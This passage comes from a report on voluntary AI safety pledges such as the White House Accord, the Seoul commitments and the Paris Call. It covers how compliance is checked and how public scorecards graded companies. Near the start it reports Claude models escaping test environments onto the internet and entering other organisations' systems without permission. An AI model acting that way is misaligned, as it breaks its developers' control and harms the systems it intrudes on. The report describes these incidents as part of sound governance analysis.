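# Industry-wide voluntary AI safety commitments and how compliance is verified

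## The pledges AI companies have signed and what keeping them means

A voluntary AI safety commitment, or pledge, is a public promise about safety that several AI companies make together without being legally required to. Companies have made at least five since 2023, alongside governments or industry bodies in the United States, South Korea, China and France. The pledges mostly concern frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and the damage these models could do if criminals used them or if the models acted in ways their makers did not intend. A company that has signed a pledge, called a signatory, complies by doing what it promised, whether or not this reduces harm.

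### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so despite its title the Accord covers today's models as well as any future system more intelligent than people.

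The signing followed a run of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reprints most of the Accord's text, in which each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

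- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees to it that the company fixes any faults;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses from outside whether the controls work;
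- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also promise to meet and work out common standards, and say it may in time "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the document "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

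The one-page Accord omits most of what an outsider would need to tell whether a company has kept it. The signatories named no auditors. As National Law Review pointed out, they also set no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence, no testing methods and no duty to publish what an audit finds. No federal agency supervises the signatories, and a company that does nothing faces no penalty. The text contains no dates and doesn't say what a board committee must do when an auditor brings it a serious problem.

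Some of this has since changed. The administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. In October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December 2026 the task force met the six signatories and agreed dates with them. (SpaceX has replaced xAI, which was on the list in September. Musk runs both.) The newest account, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), gives five milestones. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls. Reuters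 quoted the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet and review its compliance with the Accord by the same day.

The dates are in an odd order, because the auditor arrives a month before the standards an auditor would normally test against. That may do no harm, since an auditor needs time to learn a company's systems. But as Stan noted, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a board committee could hold its January meeting with no audit report and with standards only a few days old. A company could meet all five milestones before anyone outside it had tested any of its controls. The pledge about the board is only to aim for a January committee meeting, so a company that misses it has arguably not broken the pledge.

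### The other joint pledges

The Accord is one of a series of pledges. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained promises from the leading American developers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several continents went further, at least on paper. According to *AI safety institutes form network* (Hemmadi, 2024), they pledged to set thresholds at which a model's risks become "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not bring below those thresholds. Chinese companies made their own commitments through an industry alliance that December. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed together.

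Reports and official lists differ on how many companies signed the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six states and ten companies, with a note that the list was still open. Press reports such as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* give the same numbers. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine states, because Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, but only nine companies. It leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, which may have withdrawn, or an official may have worked from a different draft. The table below follows the later list.

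| Pledge | Signatories | Main promises | Deadline | Provision for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI); eight more that September, Apple in 2024 | Test models before release, with outside experts taking part; guard the files that make up a trained model; help users recognise AI-made content; publish models' capabilities and limits | None; in force until regulation covers the same ground | Outside experts test models; no body checks the pledge |
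| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first (Hemmadi), later twenty | Assess risks; set thresholds; hold back models whose risks remain intolerable; publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on testing for severe risks and responding to them | Framework due by the Paris AI summit of February 2025 | Outsiders can read the published frameworks; no inspector |
| AI Safety Commitments, Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, December 2024 | Seventeen companies at first, among them Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent | Set up safety teams; attack their own models to find weaknesses; protect data and infrastructure; be more open about models | None | No independent inspector |
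| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia) and nine states (Government of the Netherlands) | Disclose capabilities and known risks; be able to shut models down, also during training and internal use; share warnings of serious incidents | None | Independent evaluation of models "where appropriate"; no body checks the pledge |

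Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed only the Accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

Where these pledges involve outsiders at all, it is mostly to examine models. None of the signatory groups appointed an independent body to check whether its members kept their pledges. The published versions of the Paris text differ on whether they mention verification. In the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories refer to the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The same sentence in the Canadian version omits verification.

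The strength of the promises also varies within a single document. In the Paris Call, developers "commit" to disclose risks and build shutdown mechanisms. They only "acknowledge" the danger that users will remove a model's safeguards, and they "recognize" the importance of continuous risk management, which is a promise a company could hardly break. The signatories say only that they see value in exploring whether a shared mechanism for reporting incidents would help.

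The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, said he had no objection to the statement's contents. But he argued in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before." That is probably too sweeping, since outside graders have found that some signatories of the 2023 pledge kept much more of it than others. He does identify what is missing, though "teeth" is too vague a word for it.

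### Monitoring, verification, reporting and sanction

Monitoring is the routine collection of information on whether signatories are keeping a pledge. For example, an official of the Super Intelligence Force might telephone each company in January and record whether it has hired an auditor. The company's answer is a self-report, a signatory's own account of what it has done. Even an honest self-report can leave out things the company has failed to notice about itself.

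Verification is checking a claim or an allegation against evidence that the signatory does not control. An official who asks the audit firm directly and gets a copy of the contract has verified that the company hired an auditor. Not all checks by outsiders do this. A scorecard, in which an outsider grades the signatories, usually relies on documents that the companies chose to publish. An external auditor may see much more, but if the company decides which systems and records the auditor sees, the evidence is still largely the company's own. Certification is a formal finding, valid for a set period, that an organisation's systems meet a standard, and its worth depends on how the certifier gathered the evidence.

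A sanction is a penalty for breaking a pledge. It can range from a private rebuke by the other signatories to expulsion or a fine. The Accord's text includes no sanctions. The task force's October warning sounds like one, but the administration has not attached a consequence to it, so companies can only guess what would happen if they ignored it.

The Accord's external auditor verifies, at best, whether a company's controls over its models work. Under the December milestones, a committee of the company's own board is responsible for checking whether the company is keeping the Accord. The committee's directors may be independent of management, but they are still part of the signatory. The nearest thing to outside monitoring is the task force's meetings with the companies, and no published rule requires these to continue.

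### Three questions that people confuse

Saying that a pledge "worked" can mean that the company took the promised step, that people then behaved differently, or that less harm occurred. Whether a pledge worked can depend entirely on which meaning is used, as with a promise to train staff. This example and its numbers are invented, because neither the Accord's four layers nor the Paris Call includes such a promise.

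Suppose an AI company promises that by 30 June all 400 engineers who set up tests of its models will take a half-day course. The course will teach them to seal a test environment off from the internet and to report a model that gets out. It is an implementing measure, a step an organisation takes so that its people follow a rule. It is also a form of dissemination, which means making rules known to those who must follow them.

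On 1 July the attendance list has 392 names. Most people would say the company has very nearly kept its promise, although taken literally it has broken it. Either way, compliance is easy to check. An outsider who wants more evidence than the company's list can pick thirty engineers at random and ask them what the course covered.

Checking whether the engineers changed their conduct takes more work. Suppose inspectors found 35 of 50 test environments properly sealed before the course, and 35 of another 50 in the autumn. Although attendance was 98 per cent, the course made no visible difference. The engineers know the rule but skip it because sealing an environment takes a day and the release date is close.

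The training's effect on harm is even harder to measure. Suppose models broke into outside systems four times in the year before the course and twice in the year after. The inspections don't support crediting the training for the drop, because they found engineers sealing no more environments than before. Another team may have changed the network settings, or the drop may be luck. If break-ins happen independently and the true rate stayed at four a year, there would still be about a one in four chance of seeing two or fewer in a year. Break-ins could also increase as models grow more capable, even at a company whose engineers had become more careful. And if the part of the course about reporting works, the count of known incidents may rise while the real number falls, making a company that has improved look worse.

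Conversely, a company could break its pledge outright and still reduce how often its models escape. It could do this by cancelling the course and instead building test environments that no engineer can connect to the internet.

Pledges differ in which of the three questions they address. "Hire an external auditor" is a promise to take a step, and a signed contract is enough to show that the company kept it. The Accord's promise to ensure that models do not hack into systems is about results, so one incident would break it even if the company had many courses and controls in place. All five December milestones are steps, so by February 2027 outsiders may be able to tell quite precisely whether each company met them but still know very little about whether its models have become safer.

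### Why companies sign, and why they may not comply

Reputation is the most visible motive. The day after the signing, Zuckerberg wrote that the Accord "should give people more confidence" that each company's technology will work as intended. Another motive is to avoid harsher government action. In May 2026, during earlier talks between the White House and the leading AI companies, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". Those talks were not about the Accord, but the reasoning extends easily to it, given that Trump said at its signing that AI firms should police themselves.

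When one company's model breaks into a stranger's computers, customers and legislators grow warier of every AI company, and no company can prevent that alone. Common standards would help each company, provided the others follow them.

Signing a safety pledge costs little and brings good publicity immediately, but keeping it later requires staff, audit fees and, above all, delay. National Law Review observes that a company may have enormous financial incentives to release a model quickly even when tests have found unresolved risks. A company free rides when it benefits from the reputation of a joint pledge without keeping it.

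Even a company that wants the pledge to succeed can be tempted to stop complying quietly. Suppose there are six signatories, and each one that complies spends 2 and adds 6 to the value of the group's reputation, which all six share equally. If everyone complies, each receives 6 and spends 2, for a net gain of 4. If one company quietly stops while the other five continue, it receives 5 and spends nothing, so it is better off by 1. Every signatory has the same incentive, and if all six act on it, the group loses its reputation and each company ends up with nothing.

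In general, let *b* be what one company's compliance adds for the group, *n* the number of signatories and *c* the cost of complying. Let *p* be the chance that somebody detects a breach, and *s* the cost of the sanction that follows. A company that looks only to its own advantage complies when

*b*/*n* + *p* × *s* > *c*.

With the numbers above, *p* × *s* must be more than 1. If outsiders would detect one breach in four, the sanction must be more than 4, twice the cost of compliance. Monitoring and verification raise *p*, and stronger sanctions raise *s*. If either is zero, the other makes no difference. Under the Accord, both currently look small.

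The calculation makes at least two assumptions that do not always hold. The first is that the public cannot tell the signatories apart. When outsiders can see which companies have complied, more of the credit goes to those companies, and the temptation not to comply shrinks even without punishment. The second is that compliance is a burden. Companies sometimes promise what they already do. In the Paris Call, for example, the developers agree to support independent evaluation of their models "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A signatory can fully keep such a promise without changing anything, in which case an observer could not learn from its perfect record whether the pledge had any effect.

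## Turning a pledge into tests, and what public scorecards found

Most of what the public knows about whether AI companies keep their pledges comes from scorecards. Researchers and campaigners have graded companies on the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024, giving one company 83 per cent and another a B-. To reach such precise-looking grades from a few pages of promises, graders have to make choices that the pledges leave open, and some of these choices change which company ranks first.

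### How graders score a pledge

In the most detailed scorecard, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all sixteen signatories on all eight of the 2023 commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and took the wording of each from the original text. For example, the promise to encourage outsiders to report flaws became two indicators: whether the company offers bounties, contests or prizes to people who find weaknesses, and whether its existing bounty programmes cover its AI systems.

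The commitments don't specify how much a company must do to meet them, so the graders also had to set that threshold. For example, one indicator concerned "empowering" the trust and safety team, the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. A company got the point if its documents identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

The graders considered evidence up to 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model as of that date. The first seven signatories had seventeen months to act before the cut-off, while Apple had only five.

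Wang and colleagues accepted as evidence only what the companies had published about themselves, such as blog posts, technical reports and usage policies. After a manual search, they used a script to ask an AI search engine a standard question about each company and indicator, and then read the pages it returned. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they considered it fairer for each company to control its own score. But this also meant that a press report proving a company had broken a promise could not lower that company's score.

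Two of the four authors then separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6 per cent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because about half of the final answers were yes, and two people who guessed at random at that rate would agree about half the time. A common correction for chance is Cohen's kappa,

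κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *o* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement to expect from guessing. With *o* at 0.756 and *e* at about 0.50, kappa is about 0.51, so the two coders had got roughly halfway from guessing to perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues put much of the disagreement down to ambiguous wording in the commitments. All four authors discussed the 117 disputed pairs until they agreed on a score. That is about seven disputed answers out of thirty for the typical company, so a gap of one or two points between companies means very little.

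The last step is to add up the points. Wang and colleagues gave every indicator the same weight, but they had drawn seven indicators from the commitment on public reporting and only two from the one on outside reports of flaws, so public reporting counted three and a half times as much. If every commitment is weighted equally instead, the average company's score falls from 53 to 49 per cent, and Microsoft overtakes Google.

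First place also depends on whether the eighth commitment is counted. It covers using AI against problems such as climate change and cancer, and educating students, workers and citizens. OpenAI earned two of the three available points and Anthropic earned none. A grader interested only in safety might well leave this commitment out, and Anthropic would then lead OpenAI by 24 points to 23, out of a possible 27.

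### How the signatories of the 2023 pledge scored

OpenAI came first on the published count, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent). Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 77 and Microsoft 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent. The average was 52 per cent in the journal abstract by Wang and colleagues and 53 per cent in an earlier version. The averages for individual commitments varied much more.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
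|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Report publicly on models' capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research societal risks | 4 | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 0 | 5 |
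| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | 2 | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% | 0 | 11 |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero for protecting model weights. Parts of the paper give the average score as 23 per cent instead of 17. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has all three points in one set of scores and none in the other.

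The 92 per cent at the top of the table is misleading. Eight of the sixteen companies made no models that produce sound or images, so they had nothing to label and passed automatically. The other eight averaged about 84 per cent, which is still the best result for any commitment. Without the automatic passes, the overall average would fall by about three points.

Some other points were also very easy to get. Every company passed the test of joining an information-sharing forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the test of sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models.

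Wang and colleagues never refused to score a promise for being too vague, but they came close with the seventh commitment. In it the companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. It is unclear what would count as failing to advance privacy. The graders gave a point for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against the same goal. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material. Wang and colleagues doubted whether commitments this general mean anything.

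The graders also rejected some companies' claims about their own compliance. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limits. The graders counted that as public reporting and required information that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its bounty programme but didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems, so the company got no point.

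The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models. They averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Membership may help, since the Forum publishes guidance on keeping such commitments. Or the pledge may simply suit these companies better, because much of it concerns building and guarding frontier models, and several of the other signatories mostly don't build models.

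### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments contain a promise that is much easier to check, because an outsider only has to look for a published document. Each signatory was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

On 19 February The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit watchdog, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the sixteen original signatories. Ten had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, divides the tracker's results into six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short.

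By that count, ten of the sixteen had probably published something by the deadline. An early version of a list kept by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes ten of the original signatories, among them xAI, which had published a draft. IBM had only summarised its existing rules, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

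The Midas Project's grades were harsher than its count of compliant companies would suggest. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. A company could do everything it had promised and still get a mediocre grade, because the graders judged content as well as compliance. They found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

Progress since the deadline has been slow. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more companies joined the commitments after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. The later version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve that have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Only Nvidia has been added since the early version. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI,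 Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The same six still had no published framework in early 2026, a year after the deadline. Mistral nevertheless signed the Paris Call that November.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can keep its promise to publish a framework even if the framework contains very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion, whereas Wang and colleagues answered yes or no, and they took marks off for phrases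 such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a hypothetical company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. So companies can't easily blame their low scores on nobody knowing how to do better, at least up to that level.

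The commonest gaps were in things a reader would need in order to hold a company to its framework:

- None of the twelve describes a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. All scored 10 per cent or less on this.
- No company states how much risk it will accept as a combination of likelihood and severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but gives no probability that it would tolerate.
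- No company sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as the highest share of attempts to get around them that may succeed.
- Plans for models that escape their developers' control are thin, with a median score of 6 per cent.
- None promises not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

The frameworks are weakest on the Seoul pledge's promise to hold back models whose risks remain intolerable. No framework scored above 50 per cent for a clear commitment to halt, and eight of the twelve scored 25 per cent or less. xAI, one of the four with 50 per cent, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". This wording lets xAI decide both whether the risks meet that standard and whether to shut the system down.

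Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational, and the signatories never promised to match nuclear power stations, so a score of 18 per cent does not mean that a company has kept 18 per cent of its pledge. The researchers also work or worked for SaferAI, which helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. They disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check G42's marks.

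Scorecards also rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21 per cent to 20, while AI Lab Watch, an earlier scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. The results differ mainly because Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, and Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording than Meta's. The other two scorecards cover a wider range of evidence, such as safety research.

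Companies also rewrite the documents. Stelling and colleagues graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. METR has since listed five newer versions, beginning with version 3.0 in February 2026, so the 34 per cent score applies to a text Anthropic no longer uses.

### Silence and conduct

When a grader finds no public evidence, the company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without publishing it. Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they did. It accounts for seven of the 30 indicators, so a company could score zero on the other 23 without having broken any commitment.

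How much silence reveals depends on whether a company that had kept the promise would have had reason to say so. Suppose that 60 per cent of companies take a certain step, and that none of the others pretends to have taken it. If the step is a bounty for reporting flaws, nearly every company that offers one will advertise it, since a secret bounty attracts no reports. Say 95 per cent do. The chance that a silent company has a bounty is then

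(0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 7 per cent.

A company with a programme to catch employees who might steal model weights has good reason to keep the details from those employees. If, for example, only 20 per cent of companies with such a programme mention it, the chance that a silent company has one is about 55 per cent, only slightly lower than before anyone looked. The figures in this example are invented, but they suggest that the average score of 34 per cent for outside reports of flaws is more worrying than the 17 per cent for weight security, even though it is higher.

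However, security is a weak excuse for disclosing nothing. At least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, based on public documents. A company can say that it restricts access to its weights without revealing how someone could bypass the restriction.

The opposite error is to give companies credit for promises they haven't kept. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which promised in its framework to share the results of its model evaluations, then released Grok 4 without the document that normally contains them. A grader who read only the framework would have given xAI credit for the promise. xAI's draft framework had also included specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the limits for cyberattacks, and the final framework, which followed in August, no longer contained the limits.

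Some graders don't test what companies tell them. For *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center accepted signatories' written claims as truthful and did not check them against outside information. It still found that many signatories did not report on their progress at all, even though they had promised transparency and were invited several times to report. Among the companies that did answer, though, this method gives as much credit for confident writing as for careful engineering.

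A grader who knew everything a company does might still miss how well the company does it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could earn full marks for setting a danger threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the skill to find anything. Detecting either problem would require the company's internal records and evidence of how its safeguards perform in use.

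### Whether the pledge made the difference

Even completely accurate scores would show only what companies had done by a certain date, including some things they would have done without the pledge. All sixteen White House signatories reported on their models' capabilities, but a company selling a model already has good reason to advertise what it can do. After the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that it was unclear whether the companies had acted only because of the pledge. Google and Salesforce had published progress reports on the pledge, which is some evidence that it made companies more open.

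Wang and colleagues can't settle this with their scores. They didn't score companies before the pledge, and their standard search question covered everything a company had done since the beginning of 2023. The first companies signed in July 2023, and Apple signed a year later. A company could therefore earn a point for something it had published months before it signed.

A better design would score signatories and similar companies that did not sign, both before and after the signing, with the same indicators. The estimated effect is

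(signatories after − signatories before) − (others after − others before).

If signatories rose from 35 to 53 per cent while other companies rose from 30 to 42, the pledge would account for 6 of the signatories' 18 points of improvement. The other 12 would reflect industry-wide changes, such as customers' demands or new laws. This estimate holds only if both groups would have improved at the same pace without the pledge, which is doubtful because companies that already care about safety are probably both more willing to sign and quicker to improve.

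The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45 per cent. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had at least fifteen months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap reflects which companies signed early and isn't evidence about the effect of signing. Quarterly scores for 2023 and 2024 would be more useful, because if signing had an effect, each group's scores should jump soon after it signed.

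The best evidence that an AI pledge changed something comes from the Seoul commitments, which have a rough baseline. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), four companies had published frameworks by September 2024. Another thirteen had signed in Seoul but had not yet published one, so three of the sixteen original signatories had a framework.

Around the deadline five months later, ten of the sixteen signatories had published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign in Seoul, had not published any. The seven new frameworks that appeared in those five months, as the deadline approached, are hard to explain without the pledge.

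This evidence is only about publishing, and it is weaker for later frameworks because companies began to have legal reasons to write them. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to give theirs to the regulator. If a company publishes its first framework in 2027, the date alone won't show whether it is keeping its Seoul promise or complying with California law.

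### A worked example: the Accord's external auditor

The same method can show what grading the White House Accord would require. According to the text reprinted by The Western Journal, the independent external auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The White House's statement of 3 December, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), describes the auditor's job more loosely, saying it is to "monitor model safety". A grader has to choose between these descriptions, and the tests below use the Accord's.

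Larkfield, the company in this example, is invented, and so are its results. The cut-off date is 30 June 2027. The first three tests cover what Larkfield has announced, and the other five cover what it and its auditor have done.

| Test | Evidence that would settle it | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the company announce by 31 December 2026 that it had hired an external auditor? | Press release | Yes |
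| 2. Has it named the auditor? | Press release | Yes |
| 3. Has it published a description of the controls the auditor will assess? | Company website | Yes |
| 4. Is the auditor free of other paid work for the company? | Contracts; the auditor's accounts | No |
| 5. Did the auditor choose which models and records to examine? | The auditor's own statement | No |
| 6. Did the auditor test the controls directly, for example by trying to get a model out of a sealed test environment? | The auditor's test records | No |
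| 7. Has the auditor given written findings to the board committee? | The report; committee minutes | Yes |
| 8. Has the auditor confirmed that the company fixed the faults it found? | Results of a second test | No |

Larkfield's auditor also sells it security advice. The auditor read the policies Larkfield gave it, interviewed eight managers and delivered a report listing two faults. Nobody has since checked whether Larkfield fixed them. Larkfield passes all three tests of announcement and one of the five tests of conduct. Its score of 50 per cent is close to the average for White House signatories.

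The total depends on the weights. If announcement and conduct each count for half, Larkfield's score rises to 60 per cent, because three easy tests carry as much weight as five hard ones. If each test of conduct counts double, it falls to 38 per cent. Publishing the two results separately, as 3 out of 3 for announcement and 1 out of 5 for conduct, would be better.

Larkfield might object that it never promised some of this. The Accord doesn't forbid the auditor to do other paid work or specify who chooses the records, and Tests 4 and 5 are based on one reading of the word "independent". A grader who used only the Accord's wording, as Wang and colleagues did with the 2023 commitments, could answer that objection better but would have to drop the most revealing tests.

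A second invented company, Penrow, announces on time that it has hired an auditor but never names the firm or describes its task. Out of public view, the auditor does no other work for Penrow, chooses which records to examine, attacks the controls, reports to the board committee and returns to confirm the repairs. Penrow deserves 6 points out of 8. If Larkfield has published its auditor's report to the board and Penrow has kept its own confidential, a grader who accepts only public evidence will give Larkfield 4 points and Penrow 1.

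## Whether training staff and teaching the rules changes conduct

An attendance list can show that a company held the training it promised, but not whether anyone works differently afterwards. AI companies have hardly any record to study. Most of the evidence on whether such training works comes from armies, which have taught soldiers rules of conduct for more than a century, and from large companies, which have taught employees codes of ethics for decades.

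### From the course to the conduct

Training changes conduct in five steps, each of which must be measured separately: the organisation holds a course, staff learn the rules, they come to believe the rules are worth following, their leaders enforce them, and staff act differently.

| Link | What to measure | What the measurement can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Course held | Attendance, hours, content | Whether anyone paid attention |
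| Rules known | A test, preferably months later | Whether people would follow the rules at a cost to themselves |
| Attitudes changed | Answers to dilemmas in which following the rule is costly | People may give the answer they think the trainer wants |
| Leaders enforce | Staff's accounts of their managers; records of delays and discipline | Staff may be too kind to a manager they like |
| Conduct changes | Random inspections, computer logs, incidents | Other causes of the change |

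Losses at each link multiply. At the invented company in the first section, 98 per cent of 400 engineers attended a course on sealing test environments. Suppose 90 per cent of those who attended still know the rule in the autumn, 60 per cent of those who know it would accept a day's delay to follow it, and half of these willing engineers have a manager who allows the delay. The number of engineers whose conduct the course could change is then at most

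400 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.50 ≈ 106.

The figure would rise by two if the eight absent engineers had also attended, and by 53 if three quarters of the managers allowed the delay instead of half. In practice, the steps depend less strictly on each other, because a manager can order a sceptical engineer to seal the environment. This is another reason to worry about managers before attendance.

### The duty to teach the law of war

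International humanitarian law, or the law of war, limits how armies may fight and protects people who are not fighting. Governments have promised to teach it to their troops since at least the Geneva Convention of 1906. The duty now appears in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and in the Protocols that states later added to them:

- Article 47 of the First Convention, 48 of the Second, 127 of the Third and 144 of the Fourth use nearly the same words. States undertake, in peace and in war, to spread the text as widely as possible and to include it in military instruction and, if possible, in civilian instruction too.
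- Articles 127 and 144 add that authorities in charge of prisoners of war or protected civilians must have the text and receive special instruction in it.
- Article 83 of the First Protocol (1977), on international wars, repeats the general duty. Article 87 requires commanders to make sure that the people under them know their obligations, and to prevent and report breaches. Article 82 requires states to provide legal advisers, who also advise on how to instruct the troops.
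- Article 19 of the Second Protocol (1977), on civil wars, says only that the Protocol shall be disseminated as widely as possible.

These duties bind the states that have ratified the treaties, so they are not voluntary in the way an AI pledge is. But none of the articles requires a set number of hours, an exam or an inspection of the courses, and a government could arguably meet most of them with an annual lecture. Article 87 goes further than the others because it makes commanders responsible for how their soldiers behave as well as for whether those soldiers know the rules. Some armed groups and private security companies have also promised to train their people.

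### Officers with four years of training and officers with less

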